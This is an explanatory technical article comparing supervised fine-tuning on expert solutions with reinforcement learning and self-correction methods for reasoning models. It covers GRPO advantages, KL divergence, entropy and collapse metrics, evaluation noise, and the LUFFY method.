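# Copying expert solutions versus correcting one's own errors in reinforcement learning of reasoning models

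## How reasoning models are fine-tuned, and the two sources of guidance

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers usually start with a model already trained to predict text on a very large corpus, then fine-tune it on problems in mathematics, programming or science. Guidance about what good reasoning looks like can come from two sources. One is expert solutions, which are correct worked solutions from outside the model, such as from a stronger model or a person. The other is the model's own attempts, including the failures, together with some way of telling that they failed and perhaps where. Researchers compare the two because several groups report that copying expert solutions raises scores quickly but later damages the model, and some of them propose training on the model's own mistakes as the remedy.

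### Tokens, policies and rewards

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a problem and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. In reinforcement learning, such a rule for choosing the next action is called a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. One complete attempt at a problem is called a rollout. Because the draws are random, rollouts on the same problem can follow different reasoning and end in different answers.

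For many problems, a program can check the answer and produce a verifiable reward, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the standard arrangement. In mathematics, the model puts its final answer in a box and a rule compares it with the known answer; in programming, a compiler runs the code against test cases. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on these rewards, plus an equally weighted reward for correct formatting, without first training it on expert solutions. Its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The accuracy check ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess earns the full reward and a sound derivation with a slip in its last line earns nothing.

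### Supervised fine-tuning on expert solutions

The most direct way to use an expert solution is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of every token in a given text. For a problem $x$ and a solution $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ means all the tokens before position $t$. At each position the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's next token. A token at probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the loss is largest where the expert wrote something the policy would hardly ever write. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, liken this to behaviour cloning, an older technique from robotics and control in which a system learns from demonstrations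 and no reward enters at all.

### Group relative policy optimization

Reinforcement learning starts from the policy's own rollouts. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) takes maximising the expected reward as the goal and derives an update that raises the log-probability of each sampled token in proportion to the reward that followed. Raw rewards are noisy, because a score of 1 means little on a problem the policy always solves. Methods therefore replace the reward with an advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than the policy usually does.

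Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, estimates "usually" from a group of rollouts on the same problem. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of similar size to predict the expected reward. GRPO just takes the group average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts and std is their standard deviation.

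In a group of eight rollouts with two correct answers, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The correct rollouts lie 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. These advantages sum to zero across the group, up to rounding. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives a shortcut for two-valued rewards, in which a correct rollout's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts, here √(6/2). A single success among eight would get √7 ≈ 2.65, so rare successes are weighted heavily. Some teams don't divide by the standard deviation, as in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and the advantages for the same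 group are then +0.75 and −0.25.

Every token in a rollout shares the same advantage. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Imitation* that if a model reasons correctly for a page and then goes wrong, the correct page also receives a negative advantage.

The advantage then enters a clipped objective, which training maximises:

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

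The ratio $w_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that produced the rollout. It starts at 1 and changes as training makes several updates on one batch. Clipping limits how much a single batch can change the policy. If the advantage is positive and the ratio has already passed $1+\varepsilon$, that token contributes no further gradient. If the advantage is negative, the same happens below $1-\varepsilon$. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, illustrates the effect with the usual setting of $\varepsilon = 0.2$. A token at probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before it is clipped, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping doesn't restrict its rise. Unlikely tokens therefore gain probability slowly, so *DAPO* raises $\varepsilon$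 in the upper limit to 0.28.

The last term penalises the KL divergence (defined below) between the policy and a reference model, normally an earlier version of the policy, to keep the two close. *DeepSeekMath* set this term's weight $\beta$ to 0.04, *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001, and *DAPO* dropped the term on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point.

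### When every rollout fails

If all eight rollouts are wrong, the mean reward is 0 and so is every advantage. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) Apart from any KL penalty, the problem then has no effect on the policy, even though the policy has the most to learn from problems like this. Eight correct rollouts also produce advantages of 0, but in that case the policy had little left to learn.

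If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group of $K$ fails entirely with probability $(1-p)^K$. For groups of 16, *I-SDPO* (2026) reports that this probability is 18.5% at $p$ = 0.1 and 2.8% at $p$ = 0.2. The same formula gives 85% at $p$ = 0.01. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), plain GRPO solved only about 35% of the hard problems at least once in 16 tries. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong problems and relative performance across checkpoints of a training run. This is only limited evidence that the lost signal holds a model back, because a weaker checkpoint would fail more groups either way.

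*DAPO* discards groups of rollouts that are all wrong or all correct and samples new problems until the batch is full. This saves computation, but as *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects, it teaches the policy nothing about the problems it cannot solve. *Reinforce-Ada* instead spends more rollouts on harder problems, which works if the policy sometimes succeeds. A policy with success rate $p$ needs $1/p$ attempts on average for one success, so a rate of one in ten thousand makes this approach impractical, and at a rate of zero no number of attempts is enough.

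When all eight rollouts fail, people turn to outside guidance. Many datasets already include an expert solution to the problem, and the trainer can fine-tune on it, add it to the group, or give the policy its opening lines and let it finish. Training on the policy's own errors is an alternative, but some methods still need a correct rollout. *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a correct rollout from the same group to help build its corrections, and Zhao and colleagues keep only groups with both correct and wrong rollouts. Neither method can use a group in which every rollout fails.

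### On-policy and off-policy text

Training is on-policy when it uses text that the current policy produced, and off-policy when the text came from another source. SFT on expert solutions is off-policy, while GRPO is on-policy or nearly so. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines the distinction strictly by the source of the prefix, the text that precedes a given token. A rollout from an earlier version of the policy was on-policy when it was generated but no longer is, even if a teacher scores it again.

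Using solutions from the current model rather than an earlier version can matter even with no expert involved. *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions. One sampled all the solutions from the starting model, and the other sampled them from the current model as it changed during training. The two methods did about equally well early in training, but the second later did clearly better. The paper attributes this to the current model being nearly the same as the starting model at first and then diverging from it.

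### Two directions of KL divergence

Many methods train the policy to match a target distribution over next tokens, and so need a measure of mismatch. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are the same, and otherwise its value depends on which comes first. It is called the forward KL when the target comes first and the policy second, and the reverse KL when the order is swapped.

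In an example with only two possible tokens, "so" and "wait", the target gives each a probability of 0.5, while the policy gives "so" 0.99 and "wait" 0.01. The forward KL is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61, and the reverse KL is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64. As the policy's probability for "wait" approaches zero, the forward KL grows without limit, but the reverse KL levels off at about 0.69. Forward KL therefore penalizes the policy far more for dropping a token that the target uses half the time. If the two distributions are swapped, so that the target strongly favors "so" and the policy gives both tokens equal probability, the two KL values swap too. The reverse KL is then larger because the policy puts half its probability on a token that the target almost rules out. *E$^2$-OPSD* (2026) uses the customary names for these tendencies, mode covering for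 forward KL and mode seeking for reverse KL.

*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence from the distribution of the solutions to the policy. The penalty in GRPO is a reverse KL divergence, from the policy to the reference model.

Using on-policy text and using reverse KL are separate choices, though many methods combine them. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) varied them independently while training a small Qwen3 model to match larger ones on mathematics problems. Forward KL raised the small model's entropy (how evenly it spreads probability over next tokens) and reverse KL lowered it, whether the text was on-policy or off-policy. On-policy text gave somewhat higher entropy than off-policy text, but this effect was two to three times smaller than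 that of the divergence. So when an on-policy method narrows a model's output, the divergence is the first thing to check.

### Three questions inside "imitation versus self-correction"

The usual contrast between imitation and self-correction obscures three separate questions: who produced the text leading up to a token, who chose the token to be learned there, and whether anything in the training explicitly identifies the error. *DeepSeekMath* began this kind of classification by grouping methods according to the source of their data and the weight each token receives, which is 1 for every token in SFT and the advantage in GRPO.

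Distillation on the policy's own rollouts shows why the questions need separating. The policy writes a rollout, and a teacher model then supplies its own next-token probabilities at every position of that rollout. In the reverse-KL form that *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) sets out, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

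The prefixes are the policy's own, mistakes included, and yet the policy is copying someone else's preferences about what comes next.

| Method | Who produced the preceding text | Who chose the token to be learned | Is the error named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert solutions | The expert | The expert | No |
| GRPO | The policy | The policy; the reward decides whether the token becomes more or less likely | No, the reward marks only the whole rollout as wrong |
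| Distillation on the policy's own rollouts | The policy | The teacher | Not in the basic form |
| Repair of the policy's own errors | The policy, up to the error | Whoever writes the repair, often the policy itself with a correct solution in its prompt | Usually, in a written critique |

A repair continues from a faulty rollout, fixes the error and reaches a correct answer. A critique is a written explanation of where and why the rollout goes wrong. A method can combine entries. For example, Zhao and colleagues have the policy write a diagnosis of its error, but the diagnosis goes into the teacher's prompt, and the policy still learns by matching the teacher's probabilities. Large developers also use several methods in sequence. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek first trained specialist models with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then merged more than ten of them into one model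 through reverse-KL distillation on that model's own rollouts.

The disputed claim is that copying expert solutions brings early gains and then fails, while learning to correct one's own errors continues to bring gains. Zhao and colleagues argue that imitating complete solutions suppresses variety and contributes to a collapse late in training, and that diagnosing the error stabilizes training. Huang and colleagues argue that a policy under constant pressure to match a solution learns to avoid error states "but is never trained on how to recover" from them. Both groups criticize a form of distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the policy with a correct solution in its prompt. In that setup the policy writes every prefix and copies only the teacher's choice of next token, whereas in SFT on expert solutions both come from the expert, so evidence against one kind of copying is not necessarily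 evidence against the other.

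## What to measure to detect drift and collapse

Testing the claim that copying fails late in training requires a precise definition of "fails". Papers use "collapse" for at least five different events, and a model can undergo one without the others. Drift, a gradual change in behaviour that is not part of the training goal, may come before any of them. A trainer therefore needs to take several measurements on the starting model and repeat them at regular intervals, using the same problems, sampling settings and length limit.

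| Event called collapse | Measure that detects it | Measure that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy on problems kept out of training | Reward on the training problems |
| Entropy falls, so the policy is nearly certain of each next token | Token entropy | Accuracy, which often rises at the same time |
| Distinct solutions disappear | pass@k and a count of different correct solutions | Mean accuracy and token entropy |
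| Reasoning grows short or vanishes | Response length and the share of responses with complete reasoning | Accuracy of the final answer |
| Second attempts repeat the first | Comparison of the two answers (see "Training a model to revise its first answer") | Accuracy of the second attempt alone |

### Measures to log during training

At position $t$, the policy's token entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

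where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The usual logged value, as in *No Free Lunch* (2025), averages this over positions and problems. A policy that gives "so" 0.99 and "wait" 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.06 at that position, and an even split gives 0.69. Reinforcement learning tends to push the average down through a feedback loop that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes. Training raises the probability of attempts that worked, so the policy explores less, finds fewer new successes and then reinforces an even narrower set.

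This measure is limited because two rollouts can differ in wording and still use the same method. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compared GRPO with self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the policy that has seen a correct solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, reports that the self-distilled Qwen3-8B had higher token entropy than the GRPO-trained one but less variety in its solutions.

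The KL divergence from the starting model measures how far the policy has moved. On the policy's own rollouts, the trainer can estimate it by averaging $\log\pi_\theta - \log\pi_0$ over tokens, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Logging it is useful even when the training objective has no KL penalty. A large value isn't a fault in itself, but Robert and Qader cite evidence that the divergence, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets of its older abilities.

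The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of squared gradient entries across all the model's parameters, and it shows how strongly one batch pushes the model to change. A sudden spike is a sign of an unstable update, and trainers should log the norm before clipping, which would hide the spike. A value near zero may mean either that the policy has learned the problems or that every sampled answer in every group is wrong.

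Response length is easy to log, but a change in it can have several causes. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) found that longer responses were more often wrong, both in models trained by SFT and in those trained by reinforcement learning, even among responses that finished well before the length limit. Part of the reason is probably that harder problems take longer and fail more often. Shorter responses may mean less wasted text or less checking. Longer ones can lower accuracy by hitting the limit, so it helps to log the share of unfinished responses and to track correct and incorrect responses separately.

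A count of reconsideration words, such as "wait" or "maybe", is a rough measure of how often the policy questions its own reasoning. The count should be per thousand tokens, because otherwise it falls whenever responses get shorter. There is some evidence that these words matter. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), researchers fine-tuned four models, each on 800 of its own reasoning traces, generated with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, from 16.7% to 3.3%, from 16.7% to 10.0% and from 50.0% to 30.0%. The fine-tuned reasoning models also corrected themselves less often. The drops amount to two, four, two and six questions out of 30, so the size of each is uncertain, but accuracy fell for all four models. The experiment doesn't show that a model that writes "wait" more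 often reasons better, and a policy could keep using the word after it has stopped checking its work.

### Average accuracy, pass@k and distinct solutions

Two measures of accuracy can move in opposite directions. avg@k is the mean accuracy over k tries per problem, and pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k tries. (Many papers report pass@1, which has the same expected value as avg@k.) Suppose a model makes eight tries at each of four problems, before and after training:

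| Problem | Correct tries before | Correct tries after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 |
| avg@8 | 12/32 = 37.5% | 16/32 = 50% |
| pass@8 | 4/4 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |

The average improves because the model now solves A and B reliably, but it has lost the ability to solve C and D. Those problems now tend to produce all-wrong groups, which makes them hard to recover with further GRPO training. Nicolicioiu and colleagues measured a milder case with self-distillation on Qwen3-8B, where pass@1 rose from 71.9% to 73.4% while pass@16 fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

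Drawing more than k samples gives a steadier estimate of pass@k. If $c$ of $n$ samples on a problem are correct, the chance that a random set of $k$ contains at least one success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With one success in 16 samples, the estimated pass@8 is 0.5. Lucky guesses also raise pass@k. On a question with four options, blind guessing succeeds at least once in 16 tries about 99% of the time, so a high pass@16 on multiple-choice questions means very little.

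pass@k can also stay high when the model has only one way left to solve each problem. To detect that, the trainer groups the correct solutions to a problem by method and counts the groups. Someone, or another model, has to judge whether two solutions use the same method, and that judgement can be wrong. The comparison should use the same number of correct solutions before and after training, since a larger sample will usually contain more methods.

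Hochlehnert and colleagues looked for a loss of variety in four trained models and found no consistent one. S1.1-7B, which was trained on expert reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, gained 5.7 points at pass@1 and 13.5 points at pass@10 over its starting model on the 2024 AIME. In this case, copying increased the number of problems the model could solve within ten tries. DeepScaleR, trained with reinforcement learning, gained 9.0 points at pass@1 but only 0.2 at pass@10, which looks more like a model becoming reliable on problems it could already solve. Four models and at most ten tries per problem are too few to establish how common either pattern is.

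Accuracy on untrained domains, such as programming after training on mathematics, shows whether training weakened other abilities. The result may depend on the test chosen. Robert and Qader describe one study in which self-distillation caused more forgetting than GRPO after training on a sequence of tasks, and another in which it caused less after training on a single task.

Reward on the training problems is a poor substitute for any of these measures. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) increased the number of updates that GRPO made on each batch. Training reward went up, but average accuracy on the mathematics tests improved by less than 1% and pass@64 fell.

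### Does falling entropy limit the reward?

Many trainers watch entropy because a study connects it directly to accuracy. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. They used no KL penalty or other method to keep entropy up. In every run, entropy dropped steeply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while validation accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

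A simple curve fitted the results:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

Here $R$ is validation accuracy, $H$ is entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and dataset. With made-up values of $a$ = 0.3 and $b$ = 0.8, accuracy would be about 25% at an entropy of 0.6, 40% at 0.3 and 50% at zero. Entropy can't go below zero, so the highest accuracy the curve allows is $b-a$. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The curve was the same for all three reinforcement learning algorithms they tried.

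They conclude that the policy gains accuracy by using up entropy and stops improving when no entropy is left. The fit alone can't establish this, because entropy falls and accuracy rises during a run, and a smooth curve would connect them whether or not one caused the other. Experiments that change entropy deliberately are better evidence. In verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open training library, the same group reports results with an extra penalty on the tokens that reduce entropy most, such as already likely tokens with a high advantage. Once entropy in plain GRPO had levelled off, entropy with the penalty was more than ten times higher. The penalty raised average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

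Jin and colleagues used a different control with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its value before training. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising while entropy stayed near that value, and it passed that of the run without the bonus. So a model can improve without losing entropy, and the ceiling applies at most to runs that don't control entropy. They also found that GRPO made the model overconfident, raising the probabilities of both correct and incorrect responses and narrowing the gap between them.

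Low entropy isn't always harmful. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites earlier work in which training a model directly to reduce its entropy improved its scores. Jin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.89 between entropy and avg@64 on a programming benchmark, so lower entropy went with better scores. The correlation was +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark and between −0.15 and +0.09 on four of the five mathematics benchmarks. Entropy was more closely related to pass@64, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.59 on three of the mathematics benchmarks. A fall in entropy is therefore a reason to check pass@k, but weak grounds for stopping a run if pass@k has not fallen.

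Cui and colleagues caution that their relation may not be universal, because other groups saw different entropy patterns with other models or with off-policy data. Expert solutions are off-policy data, so the relation may not hold once a trainer adds them.

### When the reasoning disappears and accuracy still rises

Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning provides the clearest case of a failure that measuring accuracy doesn't reveal. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry examples. Each example had an explanation and an answer but lacked the separate reasoning section that such models normally write first, between special markers. They ran every condition with two seeds and tested the models every 100 steps on 256 problems each from chemistry, school mathematics and programming.

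They sorted responses by whether the reasoning was complete, empty, missing or cut off, and calculated accuracy both for all responses and for only those with complete reasoning. In two models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of chemistry responses with complete reasoning fell to 0%, while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. These runs would have looked successful if only accuracy had been logged.

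The damage also extended to mathematics, which was not in the training data. By the end of training, Qwen3-8B in its default format produced complete reasoning in 60% of responses. Its accuracy was 80% overall and 98% when it did reason, which implies that it was right only about half the time in the remaining responses. The model could apparently still reason but did so less often, although the problems on which it still reasoned may have been easier.

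Whether the training examples left out the reasoning section or included an empty one had a large effect. For Llama-R1-8B, the rate of complete reasoning on chemistry fell to 0% with the section left out, but ended at 71% with an empty section. Qwen3-8B, however, did better on mathematics with the section left out. For most of the models, excluding the empty section from the training loss preserved much more of the reasoning, because training no longer rewarded the model for leaving the section empty.

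Twist and colleagues also tried copying, by adding reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to the examples. Llama-R1-8B's rate of complete reasoning stayed near 100% on all three tests, but under the same procedure Olmo-3-7B's rate on mathematics ended at only 22%, mostly because its reasoning broke off before the end. This rate measures only whether reasoning is present and complete, so a model could score 100% with reasoning that is wrong or doesn't influence its answer.

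### How noise can look like a gain or a collapse

Many results in this field come from AIME, which has 30 questions, so one question moves the score by 3.3 points. If a model scores 40% in a single run, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.4\times0.6/30}\approx 0.09$, or 9 points. Part of this uncertainty comes from random sampling of the answers, and part from which 30 questions were on the exam. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the first part.

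Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that the standard deviation of scores across seeds was 5 to 15 points, and largest on small benchmarks. Even at 5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7, so a reported gain of 3 points could easily be chance. They recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. The same model's score on the 2024 AIME also varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters.

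Choosing the checkpoint with the best score makes measurement noise more misleading. If ten checkpoints have the same true accuracy and each is tested once with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score will be nearly 8 points too high on average. If that checkpoint comes early, the graph will show a quick gain followed by a decline, even though the model's accuracy never changed. People cite this same pattern as evidence that copying expert solutions fails late in training.

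Robert and Qader give a real example from the paper that introduced on-policy self-distillation. A small Qwen3 model's reported score on the 2025 AIME rose from 36.7% to 43.9%, but 43.9% was the best checkpoint and the last one scored 41.1%. The gain is 7.2 points at the best checkpoint and 4.4 at the last. The 2.8-point drop between them is less than one AIME question, so it is weak evidence of a late decline.

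Evaluating one trained model repeatedly also does not measure the variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, changing only the training seed affected the results more than any change to the data or procedure did. The researchers estimated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per method, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. By that standard, the two seeds in the study of disappearing reasoning are enough to detect a fall to 0% but too few to rank methods that differ by a few points.

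Short runs can miss a real collapse. Robert and Qader note that some collapses in self-distillation, including those tied to how often the trainer refreshes the teacher, appear only after several hundred steps.

### Contamination, Qwen models and unequal compute

A model may have seen the test questions during training. Robert and Qader report that some models can complete half of the 2024 AIME problem statements from memory but fail on tests published after their training data ended. Comparing scores on an older and a newer exam gives some protection against this problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested LIMR, a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning, and found that it scored higher than its starting model on the 2024 AIME (30.7%, up from 20.7%) but slightly lower on the 2025 exam (7.8%, down from 8.7%). OpenThinker, which learned from expert reasoning through SFT, improved on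 both, from 12.3% to 30.5% and from 7.3% to 26.0%. The two started from different models, so the comparison isn't direct, but it is evidence against the idea that gains from copying solutions don't last.

Results on Qwen models need a separate check. Robert and Qader describe experiments in which random rewards improved the scores of Qwen models but not those of Llama or OLMo models. The likely cause is something in Qwen's original training that almost any further training brings out. A method tested only on Qwen could therefore look useful even if its guidance contributes nothing. A control run with random or empty guidance, or a repeat on another model family, can expose this.

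Finally, two methods can use very different amounts of computation in the same number of steps. Self-distillation in its original form generates one rollout of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO generates eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. But Robert and Qader cite a comparison at a matched budget in which a self-distillation step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2. Plotting accuracy against total computing time is therefore fairer than plotting it against steps or tokens.

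### A checklist for running or reading a comparison

- Train each method with several seeds, and on a test as small as AIME evaluate with at least ten sampling seeds. Report the spread along with the mean.
- Report the last checkpoint as well as the best one, and pick the best on different problems from those behind the published score.
- Continue for several hundred steps or more after accuracy levels off, with the same total computing time for each method, and track pass@k and complete reasoning throughout.
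- Repeat the main comparison on a second model family and on an exam newer than the models' training data.

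## Adding expert solutions to reinforcement learning

An expert solution can supply a learning signal on problems where every rollout fails. Methods for using expert solutions differ in how closely they make the policy follow the expert's text. SFT before reinforcement learning trains the policy to copy every token of every solution. A trainer can instead add whole expert solutions to the GRPO groups, where the rewards determine how strongly the policy copies them. Another option is to add an SFT term with an adjustable weight to the reward objective. The least restrictive methods supply only the opening of a solution, or the expert's choice of token at a few positions, and the policy writes the rest.

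Most of the experiments below start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and use roughly the same 45,000 math problems, with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The papers average scores over different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a paper.

### SFT first, then reinforcement learning

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, trained a model on the expert solutions for three epochs and then ran 500 steps of reinforcement learning. The resulting model averaged 48.2% on six mathematics tests, against 44.1% for SFT alone and 45.5% for reinforcement learning alone. On three multiple-choice tests in science and other academic subjects, however, it scored 44.8%, which was 12.5 points below the 57.3% for reinforcement learning alone. Su, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization*, found the same pattern. SFT followed by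 reinforcement learning scored 54.3% in mathematics, against 50.4% for reinforcement learning alone, but 44.5% against 63.9% on two general tests.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, found that SFT changed token probabilities throughout a response, while reinforcement learning changed only a small share of them. During the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model improved while its next-token probabilities moved back towards those of the starting model, which suggests that SFT had changed them too much.

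Reversing the order gave much worse results. In their tests, SFT on the expert solutions raised the untrained model's accuracy from 34.0% to 47.3%. When a model had already gone through reinforcement learning, SFT on the same solutions lowered its accuracy from 49.4% to 37.4%, and its entropy jumped.

### How LUFFY puts an expert solution into the group

Yan and colleagues' method, LUFFY, uses expert solutions during reinforcement learning instead of before it. For each problem, the policy samples seven rollouts, and the trainer adds one DeepSeek-R1 solution whose answer a program has already checked. All eight form one GRPO group.

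LUFFY doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. If all seven rollouts fail, the mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125. The expert solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and each rollout gets −0.125, so the problem still produces an update. If four of the seven succeed, the mean is 5/8. The expert solution and each correct rollout get +0.375, and each wrong rollout gets −0.625. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero and the expert solution has no effect. The expert solution's advantage therefore shrinks on each problem as the policy learns to solve it, without a schedule.

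The next step deals with the fact that the policy didn't write the expert's tokens. Importance sampling, the standard correction, multiplies each token's contribution by

$$\hat r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{expert}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

If the expert gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.1, the ratio is 0.2. The correction reduces the weight of text that the expert writes more often than the policy would. In practice, LUFFY sets the expert's probability to 1 for every token, which makes the ratio in this example 0.1. This avoids having to match probabilities between DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen, which divide text into tokens differently, and it lets the trainer use public collections of solutions without running the expert again.

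The shortcut amounts to assuming that the expert would always write exactly this solution, so the ratio becomes the policy's own probability for the expert's token and is no longer a true correction. Yan and colleagues prove that training with bounded ratios converges to a point where the gradient is zero, but the proof doesn't show that the policy at that point reasons well.

### Why entropy fell faster, and how shaping changes the update

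Without a further change, these mixed groups made entropy fall much faster than ordinary reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the ratio. For an expert token with probability $\pi$, the update to its logit (the score the model converts into a probability) is at most $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the size of the advantage. This factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, but only 0.0099 at a probability of 0.01. The policy therefore becomes more certain of expert tokens it already found likely and learns almost nothing from unfamiliar ones, which may contain the reasoning it lacks.

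LUFFY's remedy, policy shaping, replaces the ratio $x$ with

$$f(x)=\frac{x}{x+0.1},\qquad f'(x)=\frac{0.1}{(x+0.1)^2}.$$

The slope $f'$ multiplies the old bound. At a probability of 0.01, the slope is about 8.26, so the bound rises from 0.0099 to about 0.082. At 0.5, the slope is about 0.278, so the bound falls from 0.25 to about 0.069. The table compares these bounds with those of SFT and two later methods, CHORD and TRAPO. It leaves out the advantage and any overall weight on the expert term.

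| Policy's probability for the expert's token | SFT | Mixed group without shaping | LUFFY with shaping | CHORD | TRAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.082 | 0.0098 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0.081 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.069 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.10 |

Shaping still makes much smaller updates than SFT on unlikely tokens, by a factor of 12 at a probability of 0.01 and about 100 at 0.001. LUFFY's largest updates go to tokens with a probability of around 0.08, which the policy would occasionally write.

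An ablation that adds one component at a time shows that the benefit of expert solutions depends on this weighting. Mixed groups without shaping averaged 44.4% in mathematics, slightly below the 45.5% of ordinary reinforcement learning, so adding the expert solution alone didn't help. Shaping raised the average to 47.8%, and removing the clipping limit from the policy's own rollouts raised it to 50.1%. Applying shaping to ordinary reinforcement learning lowered accuracy to 42.0%, so the benefit of shaping depends on having expert text.

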